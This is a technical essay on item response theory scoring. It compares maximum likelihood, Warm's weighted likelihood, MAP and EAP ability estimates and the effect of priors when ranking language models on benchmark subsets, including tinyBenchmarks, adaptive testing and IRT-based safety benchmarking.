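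This bias is small compared with the noise. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated it exactly for a Rasch test of 25 questions with difficulties 0.2 apart. To avoid infinite estimates, he counted a perfect score as 24.7 correct answers and a score of zero as 0.3. The bias was below 0.1 for abilities within 2 units of the center of the test, and the largest correction was 0.23, at an ability of 3.6. The standard error was about 0.5 over most of the range. Linacre concludes that the bias hardly matters in practice, but his figures leave out the infinite estimates, which are the main problem with ML on a short test.

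### Warm's weighted likelihood estimate

Lord's remedy was to subtract the estimated bias from the ML estimate. That fails after a perfect score, because there is no finite estimate to subtract it from. Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, changed the equation that produces the estimate instead. In the 2PL, his version is

Σ aⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) + J(θ) / (2 I(θ)) = 0

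Near the peak of the likelihood, adding a small amount to the slope moves the solution by that amount divided by I. Warm's extra term therefore moves the estimate by J/(2I²), which cancels Lord's bias. The resulting estimate is called the weighted likelihood estimate (WLE) because it maximizes the likelihood multiplied by a weight, √I(θ). On long tests it has the same variance as the ML estimate.

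Bechger and Partchev (2020), in *Hot on the Trail of Warm*, work through the case of Rasch questions that are all equally difficult. The weight is then proportional to √(P(1 − P)), which is the likelihood of half a right answer and half a wrong one. For r right answers out of n questions of difficulty 0, the estimate is

θ̂ = ln( (r + ½) / (n − r + ½) )

They trace this formula to a correction that Haldane proposed in 1956 for estimating log odds. Birnbaum's logistic prior adds one right answer and one wrong one, so it has twice the weight of this correction. On the 20-question subset, the WLE is 2.00 for 18 right, 2.57 for 19 and 3.71 for all 20. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimates, with a standard normal prior, are 1.54, 1.81 and 2.13. The WLE is finite, but it still changes sharply near the top, where the twentieth right answer adds 1.15.

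The table gives the exact errors for this subset at three true abilities, calculated by weighting each possible estimate by its probability. The ML row uses 19.5 correct answers in place of a perfect score. EAP is the expected a posteriori estimate, with the same standard normal prior as MAP. At an ability of 0, none of the four estimators is biased.

| Estimate | Mean squared error at 0 | Bias at 2.20 | Mean squared error at 2.20 | Bias at 3 | Mean squared error at 3 |
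|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 0.22 | +0.17 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| WLE | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.59 |
| MAP | 0.15 | −0.63 | 0.51 | −1.16 | 1.41 |
| EAP | 0.16 | −0.57 | 0.45 | −1.08 | 1.25 |

At an ability of 2.20, the WLE and MAP have almost the same mean squared error. Nearly all of the WLE's error is noise, which would average out over several tests with fresh questions. MAP's mean squared error is 0.51, but 0.40 of that is squared bias, which averaging would not remove. At an ability of 3, Warm's correction overshoots. ML does better there, partly by luck, because 19 correct answers happen to give an estimate of 2.94.

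The WLE pulls estimates toward the ability range where the test is most informative, regardless of the population's abilities. Suppose the 20 questions all had difficulty 2 and a test taker got five right. The ML estimate would be 0.90. The WLE would be 0.96, closer to the questions' difficulty, while the MAP estimate would be 0.70, closer to the population mean of 0.

### Jeffreys' prior, guessing and Firth's penalty

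Warm's weight has the same form as a prior the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946, whose density is proportional to √I(θ). Jeffreys wanted a rule for choosing priors that would lead to the same conclusions on any scale of measurement. In the Rasch model and the 2PL, the WLE is exactly the mode of the posterior under this prior. *On the Relationships Between Jeffreys Modal and Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability* (Magis and Raîche, 2012) calls the prior "test-driven" because it depends only on the questions.

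Warm knew of the connection but did not regard his weight as a prior. In a passage that Bechger and Partchev quote, he points out that a Bayesian who gives one test to two groups with known, different ability distributions must use two priors, while Warm's weight stays the same. If one group takes two different tests, the Bayesian uses the same prior for both, but Warm's weight changes.

The two estimates no longer agree once the questions have a guessing floor. Magis and Raîche prove that the Jeffreys estimate is then always higher than the WLE for the same answers, with a gap that closes at high abilities. If the 20 questions have a floor of 0.25 and a test taker gets five right, the average score from pure guessing, the WLE is −2.28, the Jeffreys estimate is −1.94, and the ML estimate is minus infinity. *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* proves that the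 WLE is finite for every pattern of answers and any number of questions, with or without guessing.

In 1993 David Firth independently developed the same idea for a much wider class of models. For logistic regression, his method adds half the logarithm of the information (or of its determinant, if there are several coefficients) to the log-likelihood. Analysts use it when a predictor perfectly separates successes from failures, which sends the ordinary estimate of the coefficient to infinity. Scoring a Rasch test with fixed difficulties is a logistic regression with ability as the only unknown, and a perfect score is the simplest case of perfect separation. Firth's penalty gives the WLE here, so analysts can compute it with standard regression software that accepts fixed offsets.

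### Simulations of short and adaptive tests

Warm simulated conventional tests and tests tailored to each test taker, with the question parameters known. The WLE did better than ML and MAP on several criteria over a wide range of abilities. Magis and Raîche later used nearly the same conventional test design to compare the WLE with the Jeffreys estimate under the 3PL. The two estimates performed similarly at high abilities. At low abilities, the Jeffreys estimate had more upward bias but varied less.

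Most of the other comparisons use adaptive tests, which match questions to the test taker's ability and so reduce both the ML bias and the prior's influence. A fixed subset of the same length provides less information about a strong test taker, so the estimators would probably differ more on a fixed subset than they do in these results.

Bock and Mislevy simulated adaptive tests under a 3PL with a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.2, and scored them by EAP with a standard normal prior. When they stopped each test at a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, half of 500 simulated test takers needed no more than 24 questions, 95% needed no more than 30, and the longest test had 38. They then ran 100 tests at each of a series of abilities from −3 to 3, and at each ability the estimates varied about as much as the posterior standard deviation predicted.

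Bock and Mislevy report a bias of at most about 0.1 for 95% of the population, which is hard to reconcile with another of their results. The average estimate followed a line with a slope of about 0.9 against true ability, which implies a bias of 0.2 at two standard deviations from the mean and 0.25 at 2.5. The root mean squared error would then be about 0.39 at 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 at the mean. Part of the bias came from starting every test at average difficulty, because the estimates approached an extreme ability from the side nearer the mean and the test stopped before they reached it.

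Wang and Vispoel (1998), in *Properties of Ability Estimation Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared ML with three Bayesian methods, including MAP and EAP. ML had less bias but a larger standard error and root mean squared error. EAP was the best of the Bayesian methods. ML's standard errors, calculated from the test information, were too small, while the Bayesian methods' posterior standard deviations matched the real errors. Sorting test takers into three broad ability groups before the first question greatly reduced the Bayesian methods' bias but made little difference to ML.

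*Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026), a more recent simulation study, compares the four estimators under the 3PL, with standard normal priors for MAP and EAP. The tests drew on banks of 100 or 500 questions and either stopped at a fixed length of 20 to 35 questions or continued until they met a precision target or another stopping rule. The WLE was the most robust estimator. When the bank's questions covered the ability scale evenly, the WLE and ML had the lowest root mean squared error. Tests using EAP tended to stop too early when the stopping rule was a target standard error. One likely reason is that the prior's information counts toward the target, even though it doesn't come from the test taker's answers.

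The two studies reach different conclusions about which estimator has the smaller overall error, and the mix of abilities could account for much of the difference. In the 20-question example, MAP's mean squared error is a third smaller than ML's at ability 0 but more than three times as large at ability 3. A normal population has about 90 times as many people near 0 as near 3, so an average over that population favors MAP. The 2026 simulation calculates errors at points along the ability scale, and an average that weighted those points equally would favor the WLE.

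Analysts can also reshape the prior to remove most of the bias it causes. In *Reducing Bias in CAT Trait Estimation*, Wang and Hanson tested an "essentially unbiased" version of MAP. It had much less bias than ordinary MAP on fixed-length tests, but a slightly higher root mean squared error.

The best estimate also depends on what the score is for. *Effects of estimation bias on multiple-category classification with an IRT-based adaptive classification* (2006) finds that Bayesian estimates sort people into several categories slightly more accurately than ML or the WLE, provided the test starts from a moderately accurate guess. The tests were not very short, since they needed 50 or more questions at most ability levels.

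In *Item Parameter Estimation of the 2PL IRT Model With Fixed Ability Estimates*, Fu, Ho and Tan simulated 1,000 test takers who answered 40 questions with known parameters, then used the resulting ability estimates to calibrate 115 new questions. They recommend MAP over the WLE for this purpose. Noise in unshrunken ability scores makes new questions look less discriminating than they are, and shrinkage counteracts this.

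### Plausible values and the spread of a population

Shrunken scores also understate the spread of abilities when used to describe a population. Under the normal approximation, the true abilities have variance τ² and the shrunken scores have variance λτ², where λ is the weight on the test result. Unshrunken scores overstate the spread, with a variance of τ²/λ. If τ is 1 and λ is 0.5, 2.3% of people have a true ability above 2, compared with 0.2% of shrunken scores and 7.9% of unshrunken scores.

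Lord (1984) notes in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Item Response Theory* that many analysts stretch the shrunken scores until their variance looks right. He considers this a rough fix because the relationship between estimate and true ability is curved, and the stretched scores no longer have the smallest mean squared error.

Large surveys such as PISA, which tests 15-year-olds around the world, solve the problem with plausible values. Each student answers only part of the question pool, so individual estimates would be noisy, but the survey only needs to describe countries and groups. The analysts calculate a posterior for each student's ability and draw several values from it at random. They then compute the statistic they want, such as the share of students above a threshold, once for each set of draws. They average the results to get the estimate and use the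 differences between them to measure the uncertainty that comes from the short test.

Posterior draws restore the missing spread because they add the posterior variance, (1 − λ)τ², which is exactly the variance the shrunken scores lack. But a draw is a poor score for an individual. Its expected squared error is twice that of the posterior mean, because the draw and the true ability each vary around that mean.

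Plausible values give correct results for groups only if the prior takes the groups into account. If everyone shares one prior and λ is 0.5, a true gap of 1 between two groups appears as a gap of 0.5, and random draws don't restore it. Survey analysts therefore let the prior mean depend on students' background characteristics. This is uncontroversial for a survey that publishes no individual scores, but an exam that did the same would give different scores to people with identical answers.

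### Priors for groups and the question of fairness

The effect is easy to express in right answers. With a group mean of μ, the MAP equation for the 20-question subset is

r + μ/τ² = 20P(θ) + θ/τ²

With τ = 1, someone with 18 right answers scores 1.54 if their group's mean is 0 and 1.30 if it is −1. A member of the group with mean 0 would also score 1.30 with 17 right answers, so being in the lower-scoring group reduces the score as much as having one fewer right answer. If abilities vary less within each group, with τ = 0.5, the reduction is equivalent to four fewer right answers.

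Lord objects that Bayesian ability estimates in general make a test taker's score depend on the group they happen to be in, especially when the test is short and the group homogeneous. He adds that leading Bayesian practitioners preferred a wide prior for practical rather than Bayesian reasons, even when past testing had shown them the true distribution. Bock and Mislevy consider personnel decisions based on EAP scores fair if everyone competing for a position has the same prior and the test measures them all equally precisely.

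The argument for group priors is that they make scores more accurate on average. ML must give the same estimate to everyone with the same answers, and Lord attributes the smaller error of Bayesian estimates to the absence of this restriction. If the true group means are 0 and −1, people from the first group with 18 right have a higher average ability than people from the second group with 18 right. Using one prior for everyone also biases scores by group. Suppose the two groups are equally large, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the test has an error variance of 0.56. Scores based on a single prior fitted to everyone then overestimate the lower group by 0.15 on average and underestimate the higher group by the same amount.

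In this example, though, separate priors improve accuracy only slightly. Under the normal approximation, they reduce the mean squared error from 0.39 to 0.36, or about 7%, in return for a penalty of one right answer. The gain would be larger if the groups overlapped less. The strongest members of the lower group lose most. For someone in that group with a true ability of 2.20, the group prior raises MAP's mean squared error from 0.51 under a standard normal prior to 0.87.

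A similar problem arises when clinicians use a test before and after treatment. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* simulates EAP scores whose prior for the second test assumes an average change. When the true change was zero, these scores were slightly biased, while WLE scores, and EAP scores with a standard normal prior for both tests, were not. The bias was smaller for longer tests.

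## What a shared prior changes when every model answers the same questions

If an evaluator uses the same prior for every language model, models with identical answers get the same score. When all the models answer a fixed subset and the IRT model has no guessing floor, a shared prior cannot change their order, so a weaker model that ranks first by luck still ranks first after shrinkage.

### Why the order stays the same

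In the 2PL, the odds of a right answer to question j are exp(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)). Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers and grouping the terms gives

likelihood(θ) = exp(θT) × exp(−Σ aⱼbⱼxⱼ) × Π (1 − Pⱼ(θ)), with T = Σ aⱼxⱼ

Here Π is a product over all the questions, and T is the sum of the discriminations of the questions answered correctly. The last factor is the same for every language model because it doesn't contain the answers. The middle factor contains the answers but not θ, so it rescales the curve without moving its peak or its mean. The answers therefore affect the ability estimate only through T. In the Rasch model, T is the number of right answers.

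A higher T always produces a higher estimate. The ML estimate solves T = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ), and the right-hand side rises with θ. For the MAP estimate, the normal prior adds one term:

T = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ) + (θ − μ)/τ²

That term rises with θ too, so a larger T again requires a larger θ.

For the EAP estimate, write the posterior as exp(θT) × g(θ), where g contains the prior and the factor that all models share. The posterior mean is

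∫ θ exp(θT) g(θ) dθ / ∫ exp(θT) g(θ) dθ

Differentiating this with respect to T gives the posterior mean of θ² minus the square of the posterior mean, which is the posterior variance. This variance is positive unless the analyst was certain of the ability in advance, so the EAP estimate rises with T. On the subset of 20 questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the posterior variance after 18 right answers is 0.27, and the nineteenth right answer raises the EAP estimate by 0.28. The argument doesn't require a normal prior, so a skewed prior or one estimated from data also preserves the order. Warm's weighted likelihood estimate preserves it too, because its correction depends on the questions, not the answers.

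Accuracy and 2PL ability can rank two models differently on the same questions only because the questions differ in discrimination. Suppose a test has four questions of difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and three with a discrimination of 0.5. Model A gets only the first question right, so its discrimination-weighted score T is 2. Model B gets the other three right, so its T is 1.5. B has the higher accuracy, but the ML ability estimates are 0.21 for A and −0.21 for B. A standard normal prior shrinks these to 0.11 and −0.11, which roughly halves the gap but leaves A ahead.

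Difficulty doesn't affect the order of the models either. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) list as an advantage of IRT that a right answer to a hard question affects the estimate differently from a right answer to an easy one. This is true in the 2PL when models answer different questions, but when they all answer the same ones, two questions with equal discrimination count equally, whatever their difficulty.

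### What the prior does change

The prior changes the distances between scores but not their order, so counting right answers is enough to tell which model did better. On the 20-question subset, a model with 18 right answers is 1.10 ahead of a model with 15 by maximum likelihood, and 0.66 ahead by MAP. The gap between 18 and 20 right answers is infinite by maximum likelihood and 0.59 by MAP.

Linear shrinkage doesn't improve the reliability coefficient either, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If true abilities have a variance of 1 and the test has an error variance of 0.2, shrinkage lowers the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.17, but the reliability coefficient stays at 0.83.

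Actual shrinkage is slightly nonlinear, so it can change the correlation coefficient a little. If the prior and the IRT model are both correct, the EAP estimate has the highest correlation with true ability of any score computed from the answers. Swaminathan and Gifford's Bayesian estimates correlated slightly better with true ability on small datasets. Since they used the Rasch model, the gain presumably came from better spacing between the estimates rather than a better ranking.

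The spacing of ability scores can also make a test look more discriminating than it is. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues. Their MAP abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which the researchers present as extra resolution where raw scores are close together. But a model with a safety score of 95.7% gave 43 unsafe responses and one with 99.9% gave only one, so the raw counts already separated those two models clearly. The ability scale stretches differences near the ceiling, and it can reorder models there only by weighting some prompts more than others.

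### When the order can change

The proof fails when questions have a guessing floor, because the weight of a right answer then depends on ability. A right answer to a hard multiple-choice question counts for little if the model is weak, since it probably guessed, but almost fully if the model is strong. A prior that lowers the ability estimate therefore also lowers the credit for right answers to hard questions.

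That reverses the order in the following example. A subset has 20 questions, each with a floor of 0.25. Nineteen have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and one has difficulty 2 and discrimination 2. Two models each get 17 right, but only model A solves the hard question.

| Estimate | Model A (hard question right) | Model B (hard question wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| ML | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| MAP, standard normal prior | 1.08 | 1.11 |

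The differences are small compared with the standard errors, and producing them took some tuning. With guessing floors, a shared prior can swap the order of nearly tied models, but it is unlikely to rearrange a leaderboard.

Much larger changes are possible when models answer different questions, because the prior shrinks the estimate most for the model with the least information. Suppose one model gets 9 out of 10 right and another gets 85 out of 100, all on questions of difficulty 0. The ML estimates are 2.20 and 1.73, while the MAP estimates are 1.24 and 1.61, which reverses the order. If the prior is accurate, the MAP order is more likely to be right, since 9 out of 10 is weak evidence of exceptional ability.

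When models answer different questions, their scores also need adjusting for difficulty, which is easy to confuse with shrinkage. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated evaluations in which some systems never faced some tasks. With complete data on 12 language models and eight tasks, plain averages and a 2PL both recovered the true ranking exactly. In a simulated comparison of eight security products against six kinds of attack, each product faced only some of the attacks, covering 67% of the combinations in total. One mediocre product faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mostly hard ones. Averages had a rank correlation of 0.809 with the true ranking, compared with 1.000 for the 2PL.

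Kang generated the answers from the 2PL itself, so the simulation shows the correction working under ideal conditions. The fit included a standard normal prior on ability, but each product had 500 trials against every attack it faced, so the prior had almost no influence. The improvement came from the difficulty terms in the likelihood.

Shrinkage can also change the order when ability is averaged over several benchmarks, even if every model answers the same questions. Suppose a leaderboard averages ability over two subsets, with a weight λ on the test result of 0.5 for the shorter subset and 0.9 for the longer one. Model A has ML estimates of 2.0 on the short subset and 0 on the long one, and model B has 0.5 and 1.2. Before shrinkage, A leads by 1.00 to 0.85. After shrinkage toward 0, B leads by 0.67 to 0.50. The order within each subset is unchanged, but the short subset counts for less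 in the average.

Using different priors for different models can also reorder them, as group priors can on human tests. A shared prior leaves the ranking the same, but it can still change which models reach a pass mark. If the pass mark is an ability of 2.0, a model needs 18 out of 20 correct answers by maximum likelihood but all 20 by MAP. An evaluator who selects the top five models will select the same five with either estimate.

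### Random questions scored by accuracy and by MAP

Two experiments with language models come close to isolating the effect of the scoring method. In each, the evaluator picks questions at random in two conditions, reporting accuracy in one and MAP ability from a 2PL with fixed question parameters in the other.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* covers six safety benchmarks. The researchers repeatedly held out 10 models, calibrated the questions on the rest, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the held-out models' ranking on the subset and their ranking by full-benchmark score. They averaged the correlation over 70 to 100 random splits.

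| Benchmark | Questions | Agreement, accuracy | Agreement, MAP ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 260 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 9 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| SafetyBench | 68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
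| SimpleSafetyTests | 63 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| WMDP-Bio | 234 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

MAP ability beats accuracy by at most 0.01 and trails it by up to 0.06. If the 10 models in a split answered the same random questions, the prior didn't affect these differences, and the losses came from the question weights. The researchers don't specify whether the models shared questions. Separate draws would have given MAP an additional advantage, because it can correct for an unusually easy or hard draw, but the table shows no sign of one.

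The comparison favors accuracy because the reference ranking is based on accuracy. On the full set of questions, accuracy would match the reference perfectly, while MAP ability has a correlation of 0.97 to 1.00 with it. This difference could explain a loss of 0.02 or 0.03 on the larger subsets, but probably not the loss of 0.06 on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Only 29 models had answered WMDP-Bio, which left 19 to calibrate its 1,273 questions. But SafetyBench had equally few models and showed no loss, so the small number of source models can't be the whole explanation.

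The choice of questions had a much larger effect than the scoring. With six questions from AIR-Bench, a fixed subset chosen for high Fisher information reached an agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for random questions scored the same way. But with over 3,000 questions from SafetyBench, the same selection method reached only 0.82, while random questions reached 0.97.

Hofmann and colleagues took between 61 and 94 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from each of six training runs and scored them on six benchmarks. They had calibrated the questions on 102 other models. Their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, repeatedly chooses the question with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate. The table gives averages over benchmarks and training runs.

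| Measure | Questions | Random, accuracy | Random, MAP | Adaptive, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Step-to-step variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training progress (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
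| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

At first sight, the drop in variation from 29.0 to 18.2 with 10 questions looks like shrinkage at work, since the prior is strongest on a short test and MAP's advantage disappears with 500 questions. But the formula for variation makes that doubtful. For scores x₁ to xₙ at n checkpoints, it is

n/(n − 1) × Σ |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / |xₙ − x₁|

Halving every score's distance from the prior mean halves both the summed size of the steps between checkpoints and the total change, so the ratio of the two stays the same. Linear shrinkage therefore can't lower that ratio. The possible causes of a lower ratio are the curvature of the ability scale, the question weights and, if each checkpoint had its own random questions, IRT's correction for how difficult those questions were.

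Hofmann and colleagues don't specify whether checkpoints shared their random questions, but the results on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, suggest that they did. At 70% accuracy, scores from two separate draws of 100 questions differ by about five percentage points on average. Over the roughly 78 checkpoints in a typical run, these differences would add up to about 400 points. A run that climbed from 25% to 80% would then have a variation of about 7 from the draws alone, but the reported average for accuracy is 3.8.

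If the questions were shared, the prior could not have affected the rank correlation with training progress, which depends only on the models' order. The pattern of gains supports this. MAP raises the correlation by only 0.01 with 10 questions, where the prior matters most, and by 0.06 with 500, where it matters least. The question weights are a better explanation of the gains. The 2PL gives little weight to questions with low discrimination, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of these have wrong answer keys.

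The rank distance measures how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicts its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same capability (MMLU and ARC Challenge are one such pair). It is harder to interpret because its definition leaves open which models the checkpoint is ranked against. If they are other checkpoints scored on the same questions, the improvement from 20.0 to 14.1 is again due to the weights. If they are leaderboard models scored on the full benchmark, shrinkage can help directly by moving a checkpoint with an extreme 10-question score toward the middle of the list.

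The average variation also depends heavily on MMLU. With 100 questions, MAP scoring lowered the variation on ARC Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA but raised it on GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 49.7 to 20.8. Without MMLU, MAP scoring would have raised the average from 13.8 to 17.2.

MMLU's value is probably so high because small models barely improve on it for much of their training, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters. After 210 billion tokens of text, the models still averaged 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On HellaSwag, where models improve steadily, MAP scoring raised the variation from 3.8 to 12.0. One plausible reason is that a few questions with high discrimination dominated the score, so 100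 questions gave a score as noisy as far fewer would.

### Adaptive tests and the strength of the pull

Adaptive testing had the clearest benefits in that study, and it needs a prior or a similar correction to get started. After one right answer, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is infinite, so it can't be used to choose the second question. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, an extension of Stanford's HELM benchmarking framework, picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate, which in the Rasch model is also the question with the most Fisher information.

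Models in an adaptive test answer different questions, so the proof that a shared prior preserves their order no longer applies. But if the test stops at the same precision for every model, the prior shrinks all their estimates by about the same proportion. A posterior standard deviation of 0.316, for example, gives a variance of 0.1, or 10 units of information. With a standard normal prior, one unit comes from the prior and nine from the answers. Every model's estimate therefore moves about a tenth of the way toward the prior mean, which changes the order very little.

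Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this design to test medical knowledge in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their 2,815 multiple-choice questions came from a Chinese medical exam, and more than 40,000 medical students supplied the calibration answers. The researchers scored 38 language models by EAP with a standard normal prior, so the prior described students, not AI models. The adaptive tests stopped at a standard error of about 0.3, after 37 questions on average. The test of the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, took 73 questions because even the hardest question had a difficulty of only 1.44, well below o1's full-bank estimate of 2.25.

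The researchers also scored each model on random subsets of the same length as its adaptive test and averaged the results over 100 draws. These estimates were too low by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.033 for the adaptive tests. Random questions gave each model roughly six units of information, so the prior supplied about a seventh of the total. The prior alone would therefore lower the estimates by about a seventh of the models' average full-bank ability of 1.02, or 0.15, which is close to the observed 0.130.

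Random questions also put o1 in third place instead of first, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a lack of challenging questions. The error was small. On all 2,815 questions, o1 and the second-placed model were 0.01 apart in ability and 0.03 percentage points apart in accuracy, and the third-placed model was 0.08 behind o1 in ability. Even an average over 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.03 in this range.

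The adaptive estimates correlated at 0.988 with the full-bank estimates, and the researchers report that both ranked all 38 models in the same order. The identical ranking is surprising because fourteen pairs of neighboring models differed by 0.02 or less on the full bank, while the adaptive estimates had a root mean squared error of 0.150, so several of these pairs should have swapped places. The eight strongest models also got higher estimates from the adaptive test than from the full bank, although the prior should have pulled them down by about 0.2. The high correlation is credible because the models' abilities vary so widely, but the identical ranking is weak evidence that 37 questions can separate models of similar ability.

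Zheng and colleagues also ran a simulation with known abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5. With 50 questions, the root mean squared error was 0.40 for adaptive tests and 0.51 for random questions. The adaptive test needed an average of 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316, while the random test needed 89. Both conditions used the same prior and estimator, so the difference came entirely from the choice of questions.

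### The "false promise" dispute

Madaan and colleagues titled part of their paper "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs". Their ten models differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights, so differences between their scores were noise for anyone comparing training methods. They scored the models on 100-question subsets from tinyBenchmarks, a method that uses IRT to choose questions and predict full-benchmark scores. The table shows the standard deviation between seeds in percentage points, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column shows what the standard deviation would be if the benchmark were cut to 100 questions and the seeds' scores differed only because of independent hits and misses on individual questions.

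| Benchmark | Full benchmark | Accuracy on 100 chosen questions | IRT-based prediction | Expected from 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.1 |

The scores also rose less steadily during training. On GSM8K, the rank correlation between score and training time fell from 0.74 on the full benchmark to 0.32 on the 100 questions. For a wider group of 70 models, up to 12% of pairs changed order, more often among the better models. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the method estimates a model's average performance fairly well but is risky for comparing models.

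Each comparison is between 100 questions and a full benchmark of about 1,200 to 10,000 questions. A shorter test is noisier however the evaluator chooses and scores its questions, and the last column suggests that the shorter length explains most of the extra spread. The comparisons don't include a control set of 100 random questions.

Hofmann and colleagues include that control in their reply, "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory", although they measure variation between checkpoints, not seeds. With 100 questions, the average variation was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 19.8 for accuracy on random questions. They therefore agree that existing IRT-based methods with fixed subsets can increase variance. They argue that this happens because the questions aren't adapted to each model, not because of IRT itself, and their adaptive method reduced the variation to 6.1. This answers the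 criticism of IRT in general, but an evaluator who has to give every model the same questions can't use the adaptive method.

For such an evaluator, the discriminations matter more than the prior because only they can improve the ranking. Madaan and colleagues also give a reason for caution about discriminations. They held out the 14 best of their 70 models and, within each group, measured a question's discrimination as the correlation between success on it and overall score. Questions that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the stronger ones. The two groups' discriminations agreed better when they split the models at random.

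## Predicting a full-benchmark score from a small subset

A shared prior can't reorder models that answered the same questions, but it can move their predicted full-benchmark scores closer to the actual scores or further away. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) developed the score-prediction method that Madaan and colleagues criticized.

### Choosing the questions

The source models first answer the whole benchmark. The researchers then fit a version of the 2PL with several abilities per language model:

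P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁θ₁ + … + α_dθ_d − β)))

Each question has a separate discrimination α for each of the d abilities and a β for its overall difficulty. The researchers tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted held-out answers. During calibration they put normal priors on the abilities and the question parameters, with means and widths learned from the data.

Each question is then a point with its α values and β as coordinates. The k-means algorithm sorts these points into, for example, 100 clusters, and the question nearest the center of each cluster becomes its "anchor point". The target model answers only the anchors. Each anchor's weight is its cluster's share of the benchmark, so an anchor that represents 280 of 14,000 questions counts for 2%. The total weight of the anchors the model answers correctly is already an estimate of its full-benchmark score,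 without any estimate of its ability.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tried clustering the questions by which source models had answered them correctly. On MMLU, this was less accurate for 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance, whose strengths differ from those of the source models, while the error of the IRT-based anchors rose only slightly for these models. IRT is useful at this stage because it represents each question with at most 16 numbers instead of one entry for each of about 300 source models.

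### Filling in the unanswered questions

The next step is to estimate the target model's abilities from its answers. The paper describes this as maximum likelihood with the question parameters fixed, so there is no prior on the target model's abilities.

With several abilities, maximum likelihood can fail even when some answers are wrong, because the estimate is infinite whenever some combination of abilities perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the share of all possible answer patterns for which this happens, as long as the questions' discriminations have no special alignment. With 20 questions, the share is 1% for five abilities, 50% for ten and 99% for fifteen. With 100 questions, it is negligible even for fifteen. Real answers aren't random patterns, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a 20-question subset is clearly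 too small to estimate fifteen abilities without a prior or answers from other benchmarks.

The researchers then keep the observed answers and fill in the rest with predicted probabilities. They call the result p-IRT, short for performance-IRT. For a benchmark of N questions, of which the target model has answered n, it is

p-IRT = (right answers among the n + Σ Pⱼ(θ̂) over the other N − n) / N

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its average predicted probability of a correct answer on the other 900 is 75%. Its predicted score is (80 + 675)/1,000, or 75.5%. This is lower than the observed 80% because, by the IRT model's estimates, the 100 questions are easier than the rest. The adjustment corrects for difficulty and doesn't pull the score toward that of the average source model.

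When all the questions have the same difficulty and discrimination, p-IRT with an ML ability estimate returns the observed score. On the subset of 20 questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model with 18 right answers has an ML ability of 2.20 and a predicted probability of 90% on every other question, so its predicted score is also 90%. With a standard normal prior, the MAP ability is 1.54, and the predicted score on a 500-question benchmark falls to 83%.

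The table shows whether that reduction would help. It gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for predicting the score on a very long benchmark from 20 answers to the same kind of question.

| True full-benchmark score | Error with ML ability | Error with MAP ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
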